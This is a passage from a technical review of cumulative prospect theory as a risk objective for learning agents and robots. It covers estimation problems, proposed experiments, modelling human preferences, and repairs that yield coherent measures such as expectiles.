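This supports the claim that CPT can make an agent more careful about uncommon failures, but the failures were mild because a collision carried no penalty beyond the lost progress. The reference point also varied with the outcome of the episode, and CPT is guaranteed to respect first-order dominance only when the reference point doesn't depend on the outcome. If a better result raises the reference point by more than it raises the reward, the agent can score it lower than a worse result.

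Overweighting a rare loss also requires the loss to appear in the training data. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 episodes and the algorithm estimates CPT-value from batches of 32. About 97 per cent of batches contain no failure. In a batch with one failure, Prashanth and colleagues' estimator assigns it a probability of 1 in 32. Averaged over many batches, the failure gets a weight of about 0.26 per cent, while the formula gives 0.84 per cent, so most of the extra caution is lost. Larger batches reduce the problem, but the weighting curves are so steep near zero that, under their guarantee, halving the error takes about ten times as many episodes, compared with about four times as many for an ordinary average.

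Prashanth and colleagues also suggest that CPT can allow for errors in the agent's model because it inflates small probabilities. Suppose one share pays 10,000 with a probability of 0.001 and another pays 11 for certain. An agent that maximises its average payoff prefers the certain 11, but the first share pays more on average if the probability is really 0.002.

A CPT agent makes the same choice at both probabilities, but only because it takes the long shot each time. With the 1992 parameters, it values the first share at about 81, eight times its average payoff. It still switches at a probability of about 1 in 18,000, and a small error near that point changes its choice just as abruptly. The extra weight on rare outcomes provides a margin of safety against rare losses, but it makes the agent more reckless about rare gains when it overestimates their probability.

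The remaining argument for CPT agents is that they behave as a human operator would. Ramasubramanian and colleagues say that their agents behave more like a person would in the same grid, because a person might take a longer route to avoid an obstacle. They didn't test this by having people navigate the grid. Such a test would be cheap to run, and it could also show whether people share a CPT agent's less desirable behaviour, such as gambling when every route looks bad.

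### A small experiment that would show the violations

None of these experiments isolates a refused hedge, a preference for concentrated risk or a reversal after a constant shift. Three one-step choices would be enough to isolate them. Each gives one option a small advantage, so that a risk-neutral agent has a clear preference. The predictions for the CPT agent use the 1992 parameters and a reference point of zero.

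| Choice | Risk-neutral agent | Agent minimising CVaR, worst half | CPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine that loses 100 on heads, or half shares in it and one that loses 100 on tails, with a rebate of 2 | half shares | half shares | one machine |
| The same choice with 100 added to every outcome | half shares | half shares | half shares |
| Two robots with separate maps, each with an independent even chance of losing 100, or a shared map that makes them fail together and costs 1 extra | separate maps | separate maps | shared map |

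The half shares lose 48 for certain, so the first row tests whether the agent refuses a perfect hedge that also has a lower expected loss. A change between the first and second rows would show that the agent violates translation invariance. In the third row, the CPT risk is 83.0 with the shared map and 85.7 with separate ones, so the agent would accept some extra loss to have its robots fail together.

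Lepel and Barakat's one-step set-up could be used for all three tests with few changes. Giving agents the 100 in an earlier step, instead of adding it to the outcomes, would also distinguish whole-return agents from per-step ones. The tasks should not include irreversible failure, because Chen found that even risk-neutral agents gamble when they are close to such a failure and every option loses on average.

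The predicted choices follow from the formula, so the experiment would mainly test whether training produces them. Noise and small batches might prevent an agent from learning the third preference, where the two options differ by only about 3 per cent. If the simple tests gave the predicted results, researchers could build the same choices into a larger environment, such as a fleet of delivery robots that can buy backups and share maps.

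### CPT as a model of people

A robot can also use CPT to model the people it learns from, without adopting CPT as its own objective. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that learns what people value from their choices between pairs of actions. Most such methods assume that people maximise expected utility. If people overweight the small probability of a collision, the robot may wrongly infer that they consider collisions extremely bad.

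The 1992 parameters show how large the mistake could be. Suppose a person would lose 100 in a collision. That person would pay up to 2.55 to remove a 1 per cent chance of it, and a robot that assumes undistorted probabilities would infer a loss of 255. The same person would pay only 40.8 to remove an even chance, which implies a loss of about 82. No single loss fits both answers under that assumption, but a robot that uses CPT can explain both with a loss of 100 and distorted probabilities.

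Tung and colleagues tested the idea in simulated corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces. They simulated each of the robot's seven possible actions 50 times in every scene to estimate its possible results. They described each result by five features, including the distance to pedestrians, progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. Artificial users then compared pairs of actions. Some maximised expected utility, while others followed CPT with either the 1992 parameters or a stronger set with a loss-aversion factor of 3.

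The measure of success was regret, the difference in value to the user between the action the user would have chosen and the one the robot's learned model chose. When the users followed CPT, a robot that assumed CPT had substantially lower regret than one that assumed expected utility, and its regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons. When the users maximised expected utility, assuming expected utility worked better, because the extra CPT parameters made learning less efficient.

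The advantage therefore depends on whether real people follow CPT in this setting, which Tung and colleagues leave for future work with human participants. Their users also didn't follow the 1992 formula exactly, because Tung and colleagues put Tversky and Kahneman's parameters into Prelec's weighting curve. That curve gives a 1 per cent chance of a loss a weight of about 5.7 per cent, instead of the 1992 formula's 4 per cent.

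Lepel and Barakat mention a related 2024 method by Ethayarajh and colleagues, which fine-tunes language models on human feedback using prospect theory's value function but not its probability weights. The value function models how people judge answers, so using it doesn't by itself give the language model a CPT agent's preferences between gambles.

The distinction between a person's preferences and an agent's objective matters most when the agent acts on someone's behalf. Lepel and Barakat imagine an agent that helps a doctor manage chronic pain. They expect a CPT agent to recommend opioids when a patient's pain is far above the patient's reference level, and to move to other treatments as the risk of dependency grows. A risk-averse agent would usually avoid opioids. The CPT agent may accurately predict the patient's choice, but the doctor might want advice that doesn't reflect the patient's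 willingness to gamble when in severe pain. Lepel and Barakat also warn that learning the CPT functions from data could reinforce undesirable biases.

Tung and colleagues' measure of regret doesn't separate using CPT to model people from using it to choose the robot's actions, because it scores the robot by the user's valuation, including any distortion of probabilities. A designer could separate the two by using CPT to infer how much people mind a collision and CVaR to choose the robot's actions. The robot's treatment of risk would then satisfy the coherence axioms, even though the people it learns from violate them.

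## Changing the formula so that it satisfies the axioms

A designer who wants a single formula for both people and robots can try to change CPT so that it satisfies the axioms. Changing how the CPT-value is converted into an amount of money can restore translation invariance, but restoring a preference for diversification requires changing the curves v, w+ and w−.

### The CPT-based shortfall

In *Asymptotic Properties of Generalized Shortfall Risk Measures for Heavy-tailed Risks*, Mao, Stupfler and Yang (2023) credit Mao and Cai (2018) with the CPT-based shortfall, which changes only the conversion into money. This shortfall is the smallest sure amount m for which V(X + m) is at least zero. The calculation below uses the 1992 parameters and an even chance of losing 100.

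1. Adding 50 to both outcomes gives an even chance of winning or losing 50. The CPT-value is about −18.8, so 50 is too little.
2. Adding 75 gives an even chance of winning 75 or losing 25. The CPT-value is about 1.4, so 75 is more than enough.
3. The CPT-value rises with every dollar added, so the answer lies between 50 and 75. Repeatedly halving the interval, as Zhang and colleagues do, gives about 73.3.

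The measure satisfies translation invariance because a position that already includes a sure payment of c needs c less to reach zero. It satisfies monotonicity because, if X pays at least as much as Y in every outcome, V(X + m) is at least V(Y + m), so any amount m large enough for Y is also enough for X. Neither argument depends on the shape of the curves.

Adding m lowers the reference point by m, so calculating the shortfall amounts to finding the reference point from which the gamble's gains and losses exactly balance. An agent that minimises the shortfall therefore has no fixed reference point that a designer could set badly or a controller could exploit.

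*Preference Robust Generalized Shortfall Risk Measure Based on the Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) describes the regulator Mao and Cai had in mind. This regulator worries about requiring too little capital or too much, and may use different value and weighting functions for the two errors.

With the 1992 curves, however, an agent that minimises the shortfall still favours long shots. A 1 per cent chance of winning 100 has a shortfall of −1.56, so the agent would turn down a sure 1.50 for a ticket that pays 1 on average. By translation invariance, a 99 per cent chance of losing 100 has a shortfall of 98.4, less than the expected loss of 99. The agent would also refuse to diversify, because half shares in two such tickets, only one of which can win, have a shortfall of −1.24, which is worse than the −1.56 for a single ticket.

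The shortfall can't change whether the agent prefers a single bet to doing nothing, because it is zero or negative exactly when the CPT-value is zero or positive. An agent that wanted unlimited amounts of a losing lottery ticket under the original formula still wants them.

### Conditions for a convex shortfall

Zhang and colleagues state exactly when the shortfall is a convex risk measure, using results from Mao and Cai. Converted from losses to payoffs, and assuming smooth weighting functions, their conditions are:

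- The value function v is concave for gains and concave for losses.
- The weighting function for gains, w+, is convex.
- The weighting function for losses, w−, is concave.
- The slope of v just below zero, divided by its slope just above zero, is at least w+′(p)/w−′(1 − p) for every p between 0 and 1.

A convex w+ gives rare gains less weight than their probability, and a concave w− gives both rare and likely losses more weight than their probability, so both curves are pessimistic at every probability.

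The last condition concerns an outcome exactly at the reference point, where one more dollar is a gain and one less is a loss. Let p be the chance of doing at least that well. The condition requires the lost dollar to count for at least as much as the gained one after applying both the value function and the weights. Otherwise, the agent would like small gambles around the reference point.

Zhang and colleagues relate these conditions to strong risk aversion, but their remark on it seems to reverse the shapes of the weighting functions. They say that strong risk aversion requires a concave weighting function for gains and a convex one for losses. Schmidt and Zank (2008), in *Risk Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, find that it requires a convex function for gains and a concave one for losses.

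An example supports Schmidt and Zank. If v is linear and w+ is concave, such as w+(p) = √p, a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 gets a weight of 10 per cent. The agent therefore values the gamble at 10, which is more than its expected value of 1, so the agent is not averse to risk.

The slip probably comes from the change of sign. The function that weights large positive numbers applies to gains when the variable is a payoff, but to losses when the variable is a loss. The slip does not affect the conditions for convexity, which match those in Schmidt and Zank after conversion.

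Schmidt and Zank add that strong risk aversion requires a concave value function if the weighting functions are continuous, but not always otherwise. With continuous weighting functions, the shortfall is convex exactly when a CPT agent with the same curves is strongly risk-averse. A shortfall built from the curves of a risk-seeking agent therefore cannot be convex.

### What has to go and what can stay

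The revised formula can keep loss aversion. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) distinguishes it from diminishing sensitivity, the flattening of the value function v as gains or losses grow. Loss aversion only requires v to be two straight lines that meet at zero, with the line for losses steeper. Diminishing sensitivity to losses must be removed because it makes v convex below zero. Removing it also removes the agent's taste for gambling with losses.

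A convex measure can keep diminishing sensitivity to gains. Zhang and Xu give an example that, converted to payoffs, is concave for gains and straight for losses. But the 1992 power curve would not work for gains in this example, because its slope is infinite at zero, so the smallest gains would count for more than equally small losses, however steep the line for losses. An exponential curve avoids this problem because its slope at zero is finite.

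The weighting functions also can't keep their inverse S-shape. The 1992 w+ is concave at small probabilities, where the conditions require it to be convex, and w− is convex at large probabilities, where they require it to be concave. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people's value and weighting functions usually don't meet the conditions.

As with CPT itself, repairing only the value function or only the weights is not enough.

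- Suppose v has a slope of 2.25 for losses and 1 for gains, but the 1992 weights remain. A 1 per cent chance of winning 100 then has a shortfall of −2.53, and half shares in two mutually exclusive tickets have a shortfall of −1.90. The agent still prefers the single long shot.
- Suppose the 1992 value function remains, but the agent uses ordinary probabilities. A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 then has a shortfall of 1.34, and half shares in two such risks that never occur together have a shortfall of 1.46. The agent prefers the rarer, larger loss.

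The 1992 weights would also violate the condition at zero, however strong the loss aversion. When the chance of a loss is 0.1 per cent, w+′(p)/w−′(1 − p) is about 2.4, which exceeds the loss-aversion factor of 2.25. The ratio grows without limit as the loss becomes rarer, because w+ is steeper near certainty than w− is near zero.

The pessimistic part of the weighting can stay if it applies at all probabilities. For example, an agent could value each gamble as if it were played twice and only the worse result counted. This corresponds to w+(p) = p² and w−(p) = 1 − (1 − p)². A 1 per cent chance of a loss then gets a weight of 1.99 per cent, and an even chance gets 75 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the 1992 formula.

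### Conditions for coherence

A convex shortfall is coherent if it is also positively homogeneous. According to Zhang and colleagues, this requires v to be a straight line on each side of zero. The conditions on the weights and on the kink remain the same.

Zhang and Xu's earlier paper omitted the kink condition. They argued that a condition of this kind holds automatically because both weighting functions increase, but the difference between two increasing functions can decrease.

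An agent with no probability weighting, a slope of 1 for losses and a slope of 2 for gains shows why the condition is necessary. It needs only 33.3 to accept an even chance of losing 100. If one position loses 100 on heads and another loses 100 on tails, the agent needs a total of 66.7 to accept them separately. It needs 100 to accept them together, because the combined position loses 100 for certain, so subadditivity fails. The 2026 paper includes the missing condition, which rules this case out.

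### The simplest coherent version

The simplest coherent version that keeps loss aversion has a slope of 2.25 for losses and 1 for gains, and does not weight probabilities. The required deposit is the amount at which the average surplus equals 2.25 times the average deficit.

If there is an even chance of losing 100, a deposit of m leaves a surplus of m half the time and a deficit of 100 − m the other half. If deficits count 2.25 times as much as surpluses, the two balance when m = 2.25 × (100 − m), which gives m ≈ 69.2.

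For two independent chances of this kind:

1. With a deposit between 100 and 200, there is a surplus of m with a probability of 25 per cent and a surplus of m − 100 with a probability of 50 per cent.
2. There is a deficit of 200 − m with a probability of 25 per cent.
3. Setting 0.25m + 0.5(m − 100) = 2.25 × 0.25 × (200 − m) gives m ≈ 123.8.

The separate deposits add up to 138.5, so pooling lowers the requirement. Under the original formula, pooling these two risks raised it.

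Statisticians call this quantity an expectile, a term Newey and Powell introduced in 1987. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, notes that work from 2006 had already shown that a shortfall with two straight slopes is coherent if the slope for losses is at least as steep as the slope for gains. The 2006 work did not connect this shortfall to expectiles.

The table compares the original formula, the shortfall with unchanged curves, and two coherent versions, both with slopes of 2.25 and 1. The last column also applies the rule that counts only the worse of two plays.

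| Position | CPT risk, 1992 | Shortfall, 1992 curves | Expectile | Expectile, worse of two plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of losing 100 | 40.8 | 73.3 | 69.2 | 87.1 |
| Two such chances, independent | 85.7 | 131.8 | 123.8 | 159.6 |
| 1% chance of losing 100 | 2.55 | 6.66 | 2.22 | 4.37 |
| 1% chance of winning 100 | −3.72 | −1.56 | −0.45 | −0.004 |

An expectile is the largest expected loss under any reweighting of the outcomes in which the biggest adjustment is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013, *What is the best risk measure in practice?*). Here the multiple is 2.25, so an even chance of losing becomes odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69.2 per cent chance, which is why the deposit is 69.2. An agent that minimises this expectile therefore allows for its estimated odds of a loss being too low by a factor of up to 2.25.

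The CPT-based shortfall also includes, as special cases, risk measures that other fields developed separately. With a linear value function and weights that depend only on the worst 5 per cent of cases, it becomes CVaR. All of CVaR's caution comes from those weights, whereas the expectile's comes entirely from the kink in its value function. With an exponential value function and no weighting, the shortfall becomes the entropic risk measure.

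### Training and testing with expectiles

Unlike CVaR, expectiles are elicitable, meaning that there is a scoring rule under which the best forecast, on average, is the true value of the measure. This is useful in practice because analysts can use the rule to rank competing forecasts against actual outcomes. Ziegel shows that expectiles are the only law-invariant coherent measures that are elicitable.

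The scoring rule for an expectile is a weighted squared error, so a learning algorithm can estimate an expectile in much the same way as it estimates an average. In the example of losing 100, the rule multiplies the squared error by 2.25 when the deposit is too small and by 1 when it is too large. The deposit with the lowest average score is 69.2.

CVaR has no such rule, but Emmer and colleagues describe a workaround for continuous distributions. A forecaster estimates the cut-off for the worst cases, then estimates the average loss beyond it, and tests each estimate separately. Emmer and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not justify replacing CVaR with expectiles in all cases.

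Researchers have begun to train agents on expectiles. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) derives a method for improving a policy's expectile directly. In a chain of four states with random costs, the resulting policy traded off the average cost against the standard deviation of the cost. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) presents an algorithm for both expectiles and CVaR.

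Translation invariance should also make per-step training easier, because its absence is what complicated the convergence proof for the per-step CPT agents.

### The axiom that loss aversion still breaks

The expectile satisfies the four coherence axioms and law invariance but violates comonotone additivity, the remaining axiom on Majumdar and Pavone's list. Emmer and colleagues warn that the expectile can therefore understate a lack of diversification.

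Suppose one robot has an even chance of losing 100. A second robot has a 10 per cent chance overall of losing 100, and fails only when the first does. Their expectile risks are 69.2 and 20, which add up to 89.2, while the pair has a risk of 83.1. Measuring the robots together therefore lowers the risk by about 6, although neither robot ever makes up for the other's failure. CVaR over the worst half of cases gives no such reduction, since the separate risks of 100 and 20 add up to the joint risk of 120.

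No choice of pessimistic weights can fix this while loss aversion remains. Let λ be the slope for losses and 1 the slope for gains. For gambles with three outcomes, comonotone additivity requires λw−(p) + w+(1 − p) to be the same for every p. The sum is 1 when p is zero and λ when p is one, so λ must equal 1, which rules out loss aversion. A designer who keeps loss aversion can therefore have a coherent measure, but not one that satisfies all six axioms.

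### What the repair gives up

The main drawback of the changed formula is that it fits human choices less well. An agent that minimises the expectile would pay up to 69.2 to avoid an even chance of losing 100, while the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued such gambles at a loss of only 42 to 44.5. The agent would pay up to 97.7 to avoid a 95 per cent chance of losing 100, compared with the median student's 84.

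The expectile fits the students' answers better than the 1992 formula does on one mixed gamble. For an even chance of losing 100 to be acceptable, the other outcome must pay at least 225 under the expectile and 274 under the 1992 formula. The students' median was 202.

Some designers want their systems to treat risk as people do. *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* proposes training machine-learning models on risk measures inspired by CPT instead of on average loss, and suggests that this may also improve fairness. A measure changed to satisfy the axioms would be a poor substitute when the goal is to resemble people. It would also predict gamblers' behaviour badly, because CPT can explain why people bet on long shots at unfair odds, as *Cumulative prospect theory and gambling* notes.

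Being less willing to bet on long shots may be an improvement for an agent that acts on its own. The original CPT agent would stake $1 on a 1 per cent chance of getting back $80, while the expectile agent requires a payout of about $224. The expectile agent therefore also rejects some good bets, such as a 1 per cent chance of getting back $200, which earns $1 on average. This could be a real drawback in work that depends on rare successes, such as searching for new drugs.

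The repair also corrects the worrying pattern in stopping decisions. When a failure would cost 1,000 and stopping costs 700, the original CPT robot continues until the chance of failure reaches 86 per cent, while the expectile robot stops at 51 per cent. When stopping costs only 50, the expectile robot stops at about 2.3 per cent and the original at 2.5 per cent.

But an agent using the expectile is less cautious about very rare disasters than one using the 1992 formula. With slopes of 2.25 and 1, it never pays more than 2.25 times the expected loss to remove a risk. Under the 1992 formula, that multiple rises without limit as the loss becomes rarer. Counting only the worse of two plays of a gamble raises the expectile agent's limit to about 4.5 times the expected loss. A designer who wants still more protection against rare disasters needs more pessimistic weights or a measure such as CVaR.

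### Choosing the slopes

The coherence axioms do not determine how steep the slope for losses should be. If the slope for gains is 1 and there is no weighting, any slope of at least 1 for losses gives a coherent measure. An even chance of losing 100 then requires the following deposits:

| Slope for losses | One gamble | Two independent gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2.25 | 69.2 | 123.8 |
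| 4 | 80 | 142.9 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 169.2 |

A slope of 1 makes the agent risk-neutral, and very steep slopes bring the deposit close to the worst possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 2.25 together with the curvature and probability weights that the repair removes, so there is no particular reason to keep that number without them. Fitting the repaired formula to the median student's mixed gamble would give a slope of 2.02 instead.

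Zhang and colleagues handle this kind of uncertainty by asking a decision-maker to choose between gambles, collecting the value and weighting functions that fit the choices, and using the largest shortfall that any of them gives. If every candidate measure is coherent, the largest shortfall is coherent too. For expectiles, this means using the steepest plausible slope. However, they restrict the value functions to S-shapes to match human behaviour, so their own robust measure is generally not convex.

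No choice of slope can prevent unlimited leverage, because every coherent measure is positively homogeneous. The original CPT agent refused the asset with even odds of an excess gain of $25 or an excess loss of $10, but the expectile agent borrows without limit to buy it, because 25 is more than 2.25 times 10. A slope of 3 would make the agent refuse this asset, but the agent would still borrow without limit if the possible gain rose above $30.

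A value function that becomes steeper as losses grow can limit the position. The shortfall is then no longer positively homogeneous, and therefore not coherent, but it can still be convex. One example is the entropic risk measure, which led to only a modest holding of the same asset.
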